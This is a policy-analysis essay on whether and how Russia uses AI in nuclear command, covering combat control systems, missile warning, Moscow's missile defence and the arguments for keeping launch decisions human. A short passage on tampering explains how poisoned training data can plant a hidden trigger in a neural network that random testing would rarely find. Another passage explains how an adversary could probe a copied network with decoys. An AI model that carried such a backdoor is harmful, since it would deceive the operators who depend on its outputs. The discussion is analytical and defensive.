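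It is hard to tell how much of this was new. Nikolai Solovtsov, an earlier commander, had already described a "third-generation" system that could switch between attack options and retarget missiles, and Signal-A, a system of the 1980s, could already deliver launch orders to individual silos. Each "generation" may be only a moderate upgrade. Sources also differ on when the fourth generation was introduced. Altair dates it to 2011, the rocket forces announced in December 2011 that deployment would begin in 2012, and the defence ministry told TASS in January 2014 that the service was adopting it along with the Yars missile.

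The fifth generation was in testing by March 2016, according to Interfax's *RVSN to begin switching to automated combat control system in 2016* (2016). It transmits combat orders digitally, uses only Russian electronic components and handles the daily business of the service's headquarters and units. The ministry said the system would help retarget missiles quickly and would serve existing and future missile systems for several decades. Its listed advantages include a direct link to launchers, which the ministry also attributed to the fourth generation.

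www1.ru's later report *New communication systems will increase the speed of Russian missile strikes* (2023) may concern the same need for faster links. It describes short-wave radio lines that load flight missions (the data a missile needs to reach its target) into mobile missile systems much faster. The report refers to missile systems "for various purposes" and does not name nuclear ones.

These descriptions of the ASBU cover radio links, spare equipment and digital messages, and none mentions artificial intelligence. Altair calls the system "automatic" in Polish, but the Russian name it prints means "automated". Stefanovich, however, lists the resilience of nuclear control circuits among the purposes for which Russia uses or plans to use AI. That could mean software that reroutes messages around damaged lines, a very different task from advising on a strike.

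### Reassigning targets after launchers are lost

Retargeting is the ASBU function closest to planning. In TASS's *Russian Strategic Missile Force new control system to retarget missiles instantly* (December 2015), a General Staff source said the system would remotely enter new coordinates into the missiles just before launch if the situation changed sharply and the leadership needed to strike unplanned targets. The source said no nuclear power yet had the technology to change a missile's target after launch.

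The network delivers the new target, but someone still has to choose it. Imagine that a conventional attack has destroyed some of a missile division's mobile launchers, and that the leadership wants the survivors to cover the most important targets of the missing ones. (If Russia fired on warning, before anything had landed, the problem would hardly arise.) The staff's work might go like this:

1. Find out which launchers still exist and can fire.
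2. List the targets that no longer have a missile.
3. Rule out impossible pairings, such as a target beyond a missile's range.
4. Distribute the surviving missiles among the targets.
5. Compare a few alternative plans and have the authorised commander choose one.
6. Send the new targets to the launchers and check that each has accepted the right one.

Fixed rules are enough to list the uncovered targets, rule out bad pairings and confirm the transfer. Distributing the missiles seems as if it might require intelligence, because the obvious rule of sending the best missile to the most important target can fail badly. Suppose two missiles survive and two targets are uncovered, a command post worth 10 points and an airfield worth 8. The first missile has a 90% chance of destroying the command post and an 80% chance of destroying the airfield. The second has an 80% chance against the command post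 and cannot reach the airfield. Under the obvious rule, the staff sends the first missile to the command post, can expect 9 points and leaves the airfield uncovered. If it sends the second missile to the command post and the first to the airfield, it can expect 8 points from the command post and 6.4 from the airfield, or 14.4 in total.

Finding the better plan does not require machine learning. It is an assignment problem, and mathematicians have had exact methods for solving these since the 1950s. The same inputs always give the same best total, and an officer can check the arithmetic.

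Russian staffs have long had software of this type for conventional forces. Denisov, Tikhanychev and Vypasnyak describe it in a history of modelling at the defence ministry's 27th Central Research Institute, written in about 2015. By the mid-2000s the institute had a prototype for planning fire against an enemy, with more than 20 calculation programs, three mathematical models and part of an intelligent decision support system. The prototype divided fire tasks among the available forces, worked out three or four variants and compared them by set criteria, within the time a staff has to draw up its concept of an operation. The designers limited its inputs to data that a headquarters actually receives during preparation. Their next goal was intelligent decision support, followed by AI proper, both for general-purpose forces.

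The first step is where rules run out, because a launcher that does not report may be destroyed or may only have lost its radio link. One formula for the odds of survival happens to appear in the organisers' notice for the 2024 conference at the rocket forces' academy, as a sample of how authors should set out an equation. It amounts to

*P*(survives) = 1 − *P*(found) × *P*(hit if found).

If the enemy finds half of the launchers and destroys 60% of those, 30 out of 100 are destroyed. Suppose jamming also silences 40% of the 70 survivors, which is 28. The division then has 58 silent launchers, of which 30, or 52%, have been destroyed. If jamming silences 90% of the survivors instead, there are 93 silent launchers and only 32% of them have been destroyed. The probability that a silent launcher has been destroyed therefore depends heavily on how well the jamming works, which the staff may not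 know.

A learning system might do better here by noticing, for instance, that all the launchers in one valley went quiet in the same minute, which could point to jamming. Burenok wants AI to make this kind of judgement from incomplete information. But the system would have only exercises to learn from. A staff could manage without it by assigning a second missile to its most valuable targets whenever the first launcher is silent. This wastes some missiles, but it works whether or not the first launcher can still fire.

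Learning could also affect the values assigned to the targets. The 10 and 8 points in the example are human judgements, and the airfield is worth 8 only if the enemy's bombers are still there. Burenok expects AI to forecast enemy actions and set priorities among targets faster than people can. In this example, a forecast changes the best plan only if it puts the chance that the bombers are still there below about 16%, in which case the staff should send the better missile to the command post. A wrong forecast could therefore change the target list even if every later calculation was correct, and an officer who checked only the arithmetic would not notice.

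### The National Defence Control Centre

The General Staff's National Defence Control Centre, which opened in December 2014, provides centralised combat control of the armed forces and passes information to the various levels of the defence ministry. In January 2020 Pavel Laptayev, head of the company RTI, said it had a large contract to upgrade the centre and would add elements of AI. TASS's *AI to assist Russian military brass in decision-making, says hi-tech manufacturer* quotes him as saying "the military does not plan to delegate decision making to artificial intelligence".

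Laptayev said the purpose was to help officers make decisions by giving them all the information they needed, including what forces were available and the situation in subordinate units. This is less than Burenok envisages, because it covers the assessment of one's own forces but not forecasts or proposed plans. The company was also moving the centre to Russian processors and software to protect it from cyberattack.

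His remark about delegation is the clearest from a builder of such a system, but it is a contractor's account of what the customer wanted in 2020 and does not commit the General Staff to anything. He did not mention nuclear forces. However, the General Staff is part of the chain that would transmit a launch order, so a mistaken picture of the situation at its control centre could affect nuclear command even if the AI had no connection to the ASBU.

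### Statements and research since 2024

Defence ministers and their deputies have since talked about AI in command more often, almost always in relation to conventional war. In TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025), the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, says that AI will make decisions by commanders and officers "at all levels" more efficient. The phrase could include the rocket forces, but Belousov does not single them out.

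In November 2026 Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy minister for digital technology, gave an interview to Kommersant about Svod, a set of linked digital services that shares information on the air, electronic and engineering situation. All six Russian force groupings were using it to some extent by that September. Shcherbinin insisted that Svod is not an automated command system, because it informs soldiers of every rank but does not direct troops.

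Shcherbinin was less precise about AI. RIA Novosti reported from the same interview that AI "for making decisions" in battle was undergoing combat trials, but it quotes him as saying only that the ministry is introducing "such systems" and testing some of them in combat. Infox describes the same systems as tools for analysing the situation and supporting commanders' decisions. The two reports differ on whether the AI makes decisions or advises commanders, and Infox's version fits better with what else Russian officials have said.

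The best sign of continuing research in the rocket forces themselves is still the conference planned for October 2024 at their academy. The organisers invited defence companies, universities and ministry organisations to discuss, among other things, how to train people to build and operate intelligent systems. Authors had to supply a certificate that their papers were fit for open publication, and the academy promised to print selected papers of up to eight small pages each in its own journal. It also accepted material by secret post and over a classified data network, and any detailed work on AI in nuclear command would probably have been submitted through those channels.

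## Artificial intelligence in missile attack warning

Missile warning is probably the most automated part of Russian nuclear command. The first warning complex went into service in August 1970, with two radars near Murmansk and Riga and a command post near Moscow. Ryabikhin lists "maximum automation" of messages among the system's design principles, and writes that an operator rarely has to make a decision, although the process could not run without people. Authors who propose artificial intelligence for this system therefore have to explain what it would do better than the existing software.

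### From the first signal to the warning

Russia does not publish its warning algorithms, but any missile warning system has to detect missiles, track and classify them, predict where they will land and estimate the size of the attack.

Satellites are the first to detect a missile launch. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes satellites in highly elliptical and geosynchronous orbits, which let them watch the same region for hours. The computer has to distinguish the heat of a rocket engine from sunlight on clouds. Ryabikhin writes that the satellites detect a launch only about a minute before the radars do, which could be true of a missile fired from nearby waters but not of one fired from the middle of the United States.

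Next, the computer joins separate radar readings into a path. It calculates where the object should be at the next reading, compares the result with the measurement, and corrects its estimate of the object's position and speed. Suppose the calculation puts the object 2,000 kilometres away and the radar measures 1,996. If calculation and measurement are usually about equally accurate, the program changes its estimate to 1,998 and adjusts the speed. This method is called a Kalman filter and involves no machine learning. With many objects in view, the program must also match each reading to a path. There are more than 3.6 million ways to match ten readings to ten paths, but the exact methods that can distribute missiles among targets also find the best match almost instantly.

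Many of the objects that a warning radar detects are harmless satellites and debris. The computer can distinguish them from missiles by projecting each object's path forward to see whether it comes down or continues around the Earth. It can also check the object against the catalogue of orbiting objects kept by Russia's space surveillance system. Ryabikhin credits the catalogue with reducing false alarms. Decoys are much harder to identify, because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path above the atmosphere.

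Once a missile's engine stops, gravity determines almost all of the remaining flight, so position and speed are enough to predict where the missile will land. For a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres, however, an error of one metre per second in its speed at engine cut-off moves the predicted impact point by about six kilometres. An error of 20 metres per second, less than 0.3% of the speed, moves it by about 120 kilometres, easily enough to confuse a city with a missile base outside it. The prediction improves as radars follow the missile and less of the flight remains.

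The computer can estimate the scale of the attack by counting the objects heading for Russia. If ten missiles each release four warheads and six decoys, 100 objects are approaching but only 40 are warheads. The computer will therefore overestimate the attack unless it can pick out the decoys.

The warning software's performance depends on how well its programmers foresee events. According to Ryabikhin, they develop the algorithms by modelling what an enemy might do, and no model can cover every natural event, provocation or unfamiliar foreign missile. The sun's changing behaviour, for example, caused problems for the software for some time.

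### Zhuravlev's case for neural networks

Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argues that people cannot effectively process the volume of images that modern radars produce. He wants to use neural networks, which he says could work fast enough and give reliable information about the situation in the airspace. Foreign readers know his argument only from a summary in Shakirov's bibliography for the European Leadership Network. The summary mentions no trial or error rate.

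A radar that followed 100 objects and measured each once a second would produce 360,000 readings an hour, too many for people to process. That is a reason to use computers, which the warning system has had for decades, but a neural network would have to do better than the existing software. This would be difficult for tracking ballistic missiles, because physicists know the laws of motion exactly and a network trained on examples could only approximate them.

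Target recognition is a more promising use of artificial intelligence. Saltini (2023) reports in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* that Russian experts name it among the radar tasks that traditional algorithms perform poorly. The radar reflection from a tumbling decoy may change over time differently from that of a steadily spinning warhead. Nobody can write a rule for every such difference, but a neural network might learn them from enough radar recordings.

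Zhuravlev's use of "airspace" may also mean that he has aircraft and cruise missiles in mind as much as ballistic missiles. Neural networks are better suited to aircraft than to ballistic missiles, because aircraft turn and climb, which makes their paths harder to calculate, and because daily flights provide plenty of examples. At the Military Academy of Aerospace Defence in Tver, Bogdanov, Petrov and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Optimal Algorithm of Recognition Numerical Model of Group Air Target*, combined a Kalman filter with a neural network to recognise how many jets are flying in a group, a result that can be checked by counting the jets. Khomyakov, Logvinov and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Regional Airspace Control Systems*, propose using AI to build a single radar field for monitoring the airspace, though only as a concept.

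The Russian military rates its own signal-processing AI highly, but CSIS connects this rating with immediate battlefield uses such as target recognition and guidance, so it is weak evidence about AI in missile warning.

A neural network would also add weaknesses. Ryabikhin considers the warning system quite open to cyberattack, unlike the command network, which its operators can isolate from the internet. Radars have to accept whatever signals arrive from outside. An enemy who obtained a copy of the neural network could test decoys and warheads on it until it misclassified one as the other.

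If one network interpreted both satellite and radar data, a single flaw could make both appear to confirm an attack that was not happening. At a workshop that Saltini describes, experts from the five recognised nuclear powers stressed the value of separate warning systems that do not all depend on the same AI data. In the workshop's simulated crises, many of them preferred traditional systems to AI.

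### From trajectory to intent

Stefanovich would give AI a larger role than Zhuravlev would. He names threat assessment and damage prediction as its main tasks. He thinks AI could help the leadership understand an attack's scale, source and possible intent, and then quickly work out an adequate response. Saltini's survey also reports interest among Russian experts in fast threat detection and damage prediction. For early warning, it lists official sources from the United States, France and China, but none from Russia.

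Some of these outputs are measurements or are calculated from measurements. Others depend on assumptions that no sensor can supply, and engineers can't test them in the same way.

| Output | What it depends on | Can engineers check it in peacetime? |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory and impact area | Sensor readings and the laws of motion | Yes, by comparing the prediction with where a test missile lands |
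| Scale | The number of objects heading for Russia | Partly, but tests involve few missiles at a time |
| Source | The launch point, and knowledge of who was there | The place, yes; the country, only if other evidence identifies it |
| Expected damage | The impact area, and assumptions about the warheads and about who and what is in the area | Only parts of the calculation |
| Intent | The pattern of the attack, and beliefs about the attacker's aims | No, because there are no past attacks on Russia to compare |

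Russia's warning system regularly produces its measured outputs, such as a missile's direction, for real launches. In May 2017 it detected a North Korean missile, and the defence ministry reported that it had flown away from Russia, according to TASS's *Russian missile warning systems tracked North Korea's missile launch* (2017). The system's engineers would have known within the hour if the computer had predicted a different direction.

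A missile launched from the Atlantic is harder to attribute than one launched from a silo field in North Dakota, because the United States and Britain both arm their submarines with the Trident. A satellite could show where the missile came from but not whose it was. A neural network's attribution would only be a guess based on where each navy's submarines were likely to be.

Damage depends heavily on the warhead, and radar cannot show what is inside it. If a missile could carry either of two warheads, one eight times as powerful as the other, the larger would destroy buildings out to about twice the distance, or across about four times the area. The forecast would also have to allow for the height of the explosion and for how many people had reached shelter. Ordinary software can run this calculation for many combinations of these factors, and the result should be given as a wide range.

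Intent is the least certain of all. Suppose a single missile is heading for Moscow, and analysts consider an accidental launch four times as likely as a deliberate attack with one missile. If both would produce the same path, the odds remain four to one in favor of an accident, however accurately the radar measures that path. A network that reported an attack would be basing that on something other than the path, probably the training examples its designers had chosen.

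If a hundred missiles were in the air, the intent would be clear, since nobody launches that many by accident. A network might detect that all of them were heading for missile silos rather than cities, but a simple count of targets would show that too. A program that assessed intent would therefore add little when the intent was already clear, and its answer would be hard to trust when it wasn't.

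Ryabikhin worries about the unclear cases. He writes that a massive retaliatory strike would not be justified even if the system registered a launch and a warhead landed on Russian territory. The launch might be a terrorist act, an accident during an exercise or a non-nuclear attack. He mentions a missile that a jet accidentally fired over Estonia during NATO drills in August 2018.

Training data widens the gap between measured outputs, such as a missile's track, and inferred ones, such as intent. According to Space Daily's *Moscow's air defense registered a dozen missile launches in 2016* (2017), the Don-2N radar near Moscow registered nearly a dozen ballistic and space launches in 2016, while defence units around the city practised against hundreds of imaginary aircraft and missiles. The real launches are useful for training a network to track but almost useless for training it to infer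 intent. None of them was an attack on Russia, so a program that always answered "no attack" would have scored 100%.

Designers would have to fill the gap with simulated attacks. Saltini warns that depending on such synthetic data raises doubts about reliability. The doubts are smaller for trajectories than for motives, because engineers can correct the simulator by comparing a simulated flight with a real one, but they have nothing to compare a simulated motive with.

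The opacity of neural networks also matters more when they are used to judge intent. Engineers can accept not knowing how a network predicts an impact point if its predictions keep proving correct, but an officer who receives a judgement of intent has no such record and would need to know the reasons for it. Stefanovich himself worries that officers may come to base their view of a situation solely on a machine's conclusions.

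Better information might improve early warning more than better analysis of existing data. Ryabikhin's proposals for improving early warning are that more countries announce their missile and space launches, that countries regularly exchange catalogues of objects in space, and that operators get better training for unusual situations. None of them involves AI. If a rocket rises at the time and place announced for a satellite launch, warning staff have good evidence of its purpose, though an attacker could lie in the announcement. Russia and the United States came close to opening a joint data exchange centre in Moscow but never did.

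The government's plans are broader and much less specific than any of these proposals. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the state armaments programme for 2027–2036, which the Kremlin finalised in late December 2025, includes plans to integrate AI broadly into strategic nuclear forces, space capabilities and air defence. Missile warning uses satellites and belongs to the Aerospace Forces, so the programme could easily cover it.

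### Suchkov and the launch of March 2022

The European Leadership Network bibliography quotes Colonel Sergei Suchkov, head of the main missile attack warning centre, on how his staff handled a North Korean launch in March 2022. He said the radars and command posts established that they had detected a launch. The staff then comprehensively analysed the missile's parameters and made the final decision on whether the launch was valid.

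North Korea launched more than one missile that month, and it is not clear which one Suchkov meant. The most prominent was the intercontinental missile of 24 March, which climbed to more than 6,200 kilometres and came down only 1,080 kilometres from the launch site, according to Open Nuclear Network's *24 March 2022 DPRK ICBM Test* (2022). A missile on its way to a distant country would normally fly much lower and much farther. If this was Suchkov's example, the staff had to judge an unusual trajectory.

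By "valid" he probably meant that the equipment had detected a real missile. Whether a missile is real is a narrower question than why it was launched. The staff were judging very few missiles, in a month when nobody expected North Korea to attack Russia. Suchkov's account is good evidence that people check the machine's result in peacetime. In a large attack they would have much less time for each missile.

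Suchkov's published plans are mostly about radars. Army Recognition's *Russia missile attack early warning system to get new-generation radars by 2030* (2022) reports that he promised upgraded stations in the Krasnodar and Irkutsk regions and new, more jam-resistant equipment in the Leningrad region. The report does not mention AI, but it notes that the Voronezh-DM, one of the newer radars, needs fewer operators than earlier models.

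### The Don-2N radar

Automation has gone further in the missile defence of Moscow. Its main radar, the Don-2N, is at Sofrino, outside the city. It can track more than 100 complex ballistic targets automatically, but people still have to "press the button" to launch interceptors, according to the European Leadership Network bibliography. A complex target is a warhead and the decoys and debris flying with it.

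Major General Sergei Grabchuk, the commander of the missile defence force, described the response to a missile launch in an interview reported in DefenceTalk's *How Quickly Moscow's Defences Can Thwart Missile Attack*. Satellites record the launch, and the warning radars follow the missile. If it is heading for Moscow, the warning system passes the target's data to the missile defence system. The Don-2N radar then separates warheads from decoys, keeps refining its estimates of their paths, and guides the interceptors.

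Other Russian descriptions of the system give no obvious role to a person pressing a button. In TASS's *Moscow's missile defense provides protection from any current, future missiles*, Grabchuk himself says that in wartime the system is responsible for "automatically eliminating" warheads. Colonel Andrei Cheburin of the Aerospace Forces said in Sputnik International's *Super Brain* (2016) that the whole system works automatically because the human brain is too slow to choose an interceptor in a fraction of a second. The military commentator Khodarenok, quoted by Sputnik International (2017), called the system "completely autonomous", including the authorisation to launch.

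Most of these accounts could be true together, judging by the time available. Sputnik International gives the radar's range against warheads as 3,700 kilometres and the interceptors' range as 60, and Grabchuk puts a warhead's speed at up to seven kilometres per second. At that speed, a warhead takes nearly nine minutes to cover 3,700 kilometres but less than nine seconds to cover the last 60. A commander would have time to authorise the defence as a whole, but nobody would have time to choose an interceptor for each warhead and decide when to fire it. One press of the button could therefore start a battle that the computer conducts by itself. Khodarenok's version would still be wrong, unless he meant the authorisation of each interceptor.

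Recognising decoys is vital for this system because it has few interceptors. *Missile Defense In Russia* describes a force that has had only short-range interceptors since about 2006, and Sputnik International counted 68 of them in 2016. The Don-2N can track more targets than that. If it mistook decoys for warheads, the defence could use up its interceptors before the last warheads arrived. A neural network that sorted warheads from decoys more accurately would improve the defence.

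Moscow's missile defence is a poor model for nuclear retaliation. An interceptor fired at a false target is wasted and may cause damage near Moscow, but it doesn't attack another country. A delay of a few seconds can also lose a missile defence battle, so the argument for automatic fire is much stronger there than in retaliation.

### Where Anoshko draws the line

Yury Anoshko, director general of the company Radio Technical and Information Systems, accepts the use of AI in missile warning for mathematical calculations and for diagnosing faults in the stations. He insists that people must make the decisions based on warning data because, in the European Leadership Network bibliography's summary, a software error could have "irreversible consequences". He also refers to the film *Terminator*, in which a military computer starts a nuclear war.

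The point about errors is sound, though the film adds nothing to the argument. It applies to conventional software as much as to AI. The warning computer already raises the threat level without human approval, and a fault in its code could make it do so wrongly. Anoshko's position makes sense if raising the threat level counts as a calculation, which people can still overrule, and the response to it counts as a decision. It is unclear from the summary whether he would class an estimate of the attacker's intent as a calculation or a decision. A program that produced one would only be calculating, but its estimate could determine the leadership's decision.

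The proposal to use AI for fault diagnosis is modest, because it would extend an automatic subsystem that, according to Ryabikhin, already monitors the warning system's readiness and performance. Most mistakes would be easy to correct. If the program identified a working part as faulty, for example, a technician would replace it unnecessarily.

The diagnostic program's more serious mistake would be to report that a faulty radar is working properly. An officer judging an unexpected alarm will want to know whether the radar that raised it is working properly, and a wrong answer would make a false alarm more convincing. Anoshko's rule would leave the decision with the officer, but the officer would rely on the program to make it. Engineers could reduce this danger by keeping the program separate from the software that processes the radar's signals, so that one fault was less likely to affect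 both.

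## Why authors keep the launch decision human

Most Russian writing on nuclear command shares Anoshko's rule that machines may calculate but people must decide. According to the European Leadership Network bibliography, military scholars strongly agree that no level of AI should exclude people from the control of nuclear missile systems. It names one scholar who holds this view, Igor Fazletdinov.

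The commander of the rocket forces, Colonel General Karakayev, takes a similar position. According to the bibliography, he says that the system for delivering combat orders is automated but not automatic. He also rejects the idea that progress in AI will lead the service to give up its duty shifts. He does not oppose automation in general, and he told the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda, in an interview reported by TASS, that his force's drone fleet had more than doubled in 2025.

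Summaries of the bibliography paraphrase Fazletdinov and Karakayev and give no place or date for either statement. Both statements must be older than the bibliography, which the European Leadership Network published on 13 November 2023. Fazletdinov's covers the control of nuclear systems as a whole but requires only that people are not excluded. Karakayev's covers the delivery of an order that the leadership has already given, so a machine could recommend the strike without contradicting him.

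The defence ministry's public position is just as general. Bendett (2023) reports in *Russian military debates AI development and use* that ministry officials always leave the final decision to the human commander. In March 2023 the ministry released a document that requires human control over many aspects of military AI. Bendett describes it as the only official public document on the use of AI across the armed forces.

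### Deciding, vetoing and carrying out

A person "in the loop" of a nuclear launch can have one of three jobs:

- deciding, where the machine may advise but no missile flies until the person orders it;
- vetoing, where the machine will launch unless the person stops it in time;
- carrying out, where somebody else has decided and the person performs the steps that fire the missile.

The difference between deciding on a launch and vetoing one matters when the responsible officer does nothing. Suppose the warning system raises a false alarm while a broken communications link cuts the officer off. Russia does not fire if the officer has to decide on the launch, but the missiles launch by mistake if the officer can only veto it. In a real attack, the same broken link would prevent retaliation if the officer had to decide and allow it if the officer only had a veto, which is why a veto might appeal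 to planners who fear losing their leaders.

In the Russian chain of command, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff decide whether to launch, and the missile crews carry out the order. Nothing in the known chain launches by itself, so nobody in it has a veto over an automatic launch. The satellite operator comes closest, because he can object that a warning is false, but the alarm may already have gone up the chain.

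Any of the three jobs would satisfy Fazletdinov's condition. Karakayev would keep humans in the job of carrying out orders. They are a safeguard: when a false order went out in the mid-1970s, only one of about thirty command centres complied. The new combat control system could weaken this safeguard because, according to TASS's *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces upgrade combat control systems*, it will send orders directly to launchers, bypassing everything in between.

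If three command posts and a launch crew each had a 50% chance of noticing and stopping a mistaken order, it would get past all four about 6% of the time. If the order bypassed the command posts and went straight to the launcher, it would get past the crew half the time. Authentication codes would not help, because a mistaken order from the real leadership carries valid codes. The service could therefore keep every duty shift, as Karakayev promises, and still lose most of the protection the shifts used to provide.

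### An error that nobody can undo

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and Anoshko had this in mind when he warned of irreversible consequences. The philosopher Ekaterina Gnatik makes a similar point about military AI in general in *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), where she warns that a wrong decision by a digital service may do unacceptable harm.

A president's mistaken launch order is just as irreversible as a machine's, so irreversibility alone does not justify keeping the decision human. The argument also requires that people make fewer such mistakes than machines, or that they make different ones. The second claim is much easier to defend. Suppose a machine falsely reports an attack once every ten years, and an officer recognises nine out of ten false reports. If the machine could launch by itself, it would start a war by mistake about once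 a decade. With the officer in between, this would happen about once a century. The officer does not have to be better than the machine, but does have to judge independently of it, so automation bias would reduce the benefit.

At the annual meeting of the Valdai discussion club on 1 October 2026, Vladimir Putin used the false alarm of September 1983 to argue for human judgment. He said that an ordinary machine or algorithm would have taken the report of five American missiles as direct grounds for a retaliatory strike. Petrov, an experienced Soviet officer, doubted the report and was right. According to Vesti.ru's *Putin recalled the story of a Soviet missile officer* (2026), Putin also credited people with intuition and a gift for unusual solutions that are sometimes the only correct ones.

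The Petrov example is weaker than it sounds. A program would also have rejected the alarm if it had required radar to confirm the launches, or if its designers had included a rule that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Petrov's advantage was that he could doubt the report for reasons nobody had written down in advance. A program with fixed rules can't do that, and the designers of the Soviet software had not foreseen the lighting conditions that caused the false alarm.

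Petrov's job was to assess evidence. He could not order a launch, veto one or fire a missile. If anything, his case is a reason to keep people in the warning centre rather than leave the assessment to a machine, even when the president makes the final decision.

### Software that fails or comes under attack

Anoshko worries about software errors. Zatsarinny and Ivanov (2025), of the Russian Academy of Sciences' research centre for computer science and control, warn of deliberate attacks. *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security* lists two kinds, manipulation of a system's training data and attacks on the trained model. The paper covers military AI in general and doesn't discuss nuclear forces.

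Manipulated training data can be very hard to detect. An attacker might add examples that teach a neural network to behave normally except when a particular signal pattern appears. If that pattern occurred by chance in one input in a million, engineers running 10,000 random tests would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The attacker, who knows the pattern, could transmit it at any time. Zatsarinny and Ivanov call for better ways of finding such weaknesses, carefully selected training data and extensive experiments. These would help, but random testing could not rule out a hidden pattern, however many tests were run.

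Zatsarinny and Ivanov write that Russia has practically no domestic hardware or software for trustworthy AI, and that most Russian AI development still relies on foreign programming tools, operating systems and equipment. Adding such AI to the ASBU would bring back the dependence on foreign suppliers that the defence ministry tried to remove by using only Russian components.

The risk of tampering counts against letting a machine advise the president as much as against letting it launch missiles. An enemy who cannot forge a launch order might still corrupt the program that estimates the size of an attack, and the president could then give a genuine order based on false information. The launch crews would not catch the error, because the order itself would look normal. The president could catch it, but only with information that had not passed through the same software, such as a report from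 a separate radar or a telephone call to Washington.

The argument also applies to the present warning software, which can fail or come under attack. The Soviet Union and Russia have accepted that risk for decades by having people decide whether an alarm leads to a launch order.

### Reasoning that nobody can check

Neural networks are more opaque than conventional software. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, observes that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessments or recommendations are correct. This uncertainty is more serious in nuclear matters because the consequences of an error are so severe.

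Gnatik adds that operators cannot properly check the results of such "black boxes" and should not trust them automatically. Weapons with AI also leave operators less time to understand what is happening. Gnatik concludes that the main threat is removing people from decisions, and that it is dangerous to go beyond algorithms that people clearly understand.

Of the arguments for human control, this is the most direct objection to machine advice. If a network recommends a strike and nobody can find out why, a president who follows the recommendation is approving it without being able to check it. Gallyamov, a Russian author writing about American nuclear command, likewise argues that nominally keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee real control.

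The objection that machines are opaque does not apply to some kinds of machine launch. An automatic version of Perimeter could launch on the two conditions that the Soviet design set for the reserve command post, nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Everyone would understand how that rule worked. Anyone who rejects such a machine needs another reason, such as that the sensors might be wrong or that the leadership might not have wanted to fire.

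This argument is also in some tension with Putin's praise of intuition, because an officer's hunch is hard to inspect too. Colleagues can at least question officers, who can explain, if incompletely, what they saw and what they are unsure about. But an officer who could give no reasons for a good hunch would still have trouble persuading the General Staff.

Zatsarinny and Ivanov want the authorities to make AI more explainable and predictable by rewriting the standards and certification procedures for military equipment. The European Leadership Network report suggests learning from fields where safety audits of AI are more mature. Audits could make a neural network acceptable for recognising decoys, but a recommendation to launch is as hard to test in peacetime as an estimate of intent.

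### Who answers for the strike

Vasily Burenok is best known for promoting AI in military command, but he also compiled one of the fuller Russian lists of objections. *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* (Burenok 2021), which grew out of a talk at the defence ministry's Army-2021 forum, describes eight problems, mostly legal. It concerns weapons in general and never mentions nuclear launch, so its relevance to missiles is an inference.

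| Burenok's problem | The question he raises | Relevance to a nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | How can a system be made to obey the laws of war? | Small. Those laws forbid disproportionate attacks, and a large nuclear strike would be hard to reconcile with them whoever ordered it |
| "The judge" | Who answers for a crime that a machine decided on? | Great |
| "The bad parent" | How can states stop developers who ignore the law, such as terrorists? | Small, since only the state could automate its own missile forces |
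| Hacking | Can anyone guarantee protection against malicious programs? | Great, for advice as well as launch |
| "Mental stability" | Could jamming, radiation or blast derange an AI that resembles a human mind? | Speculative, but a system for retaliation would have to survive all three |
| "Bad upbringing" | How can designers limit a system that improves itself? | Great if the system keeps learning on duty, small if they freeze it |
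| Humane behaviour | Will the system spare the wounded and those who surrender? | Small, because a nuclear warhead spares nobody near the explosion |
| Lost motivation | Why should soldiers learn skills that a machine has taken over? | Greater for advice, since officers who seldom judge an alarm themselves would get worse at it |

The problem of the judge is the most important for nuclear command. Burenok writes that until now it was always possible to find and punish whoever committed or ordered a war crime, as at Nuremberg. If an AI system made the decision, the developer, the commander or somebody else might be responsible. Some specialists would blame the commander, but Burenok doubts that this is right, because a commander cannot control such a system, especially a "strong" one with near-human intelligence. He sees no obvious solution. Lawyers have not settled the matter either. In *Artificial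 Intelligence and International Crimes*, Evseev (2025) compares approaches to who should answer for the unlawful use of autonomous weapons.

In the case of nuclear war, the argument must rest on what happens before the launch, because after a full exchange of strikes there might be no court left to try anyone. A leader who will have to live with the order, and perhaps defend it, has a strong reason to ask whether the alarm is real, whereas designers would have to build that caution into a program.

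Burenok's description of Nuremberg covers both the person who gives the order and the person who carries it out. Responsibility is much less clear for an officer who had three minutes to veto a machine's launch and failed to, because that officer neither ordered the strike nor fired the missile and may only have hesitated. The problem of the judge is therefore a reason to have a person make the launch decision rather than only hold a veto over it.

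A leader who accepts a machine's advice remains responsible for the launch order only if the leader could have judged that advice. Burenok thinks it may be unfair to blame a commander for a system outside the commander's control. The same doubt applies to a leader who has a few minutes to decide and a recommendation that nobody can explain.

Burenok does not conclude that armies should do without AI. He reports that specialists want an international agreement and national rules that would make technical safeguards compulsory. He dismisses the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as a declaration of good intentions with no mechanism to implement them. As far as the public can see, the same criticism applies to the Russian ministry's assurance that a human commander always makes the final decision.

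### A political decision

Most of the arguments so far would no longer apply to a sufficiently reliable, secure and explainable program, and the rest would be weaker. But the argument that a launch is a political decision does not depend on how good the program is.

In October 2016, Dmitry Rogozin, then deputy prime minister, told students and scientists at Tomsk Polytechnic University that he was less worried that Russia would give in to NATO than that "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike* (2016). He was defending the human role in deciding whether to strike, and he described it as a right that belongs to somebody rather than a task that a machine might do better or worse. But he was expressing a fear about the future, not announcing a rule, and he added that hypersonic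 warheads would soon change Russia's security.

A program can work out the best way to reach an aim, but somebody has to give it the aim, even when the facts are certain. Suppose ten warheads have destroyed ten missile silos in a thinly populated region, and everyone agrees on who fired them. Russia could strike the attacker's silos, strike its cities, or hold its fire and demand an end to the war. More data would not settle the choice, because it depends on what the leaders want to save and what risks they will accept to save it.

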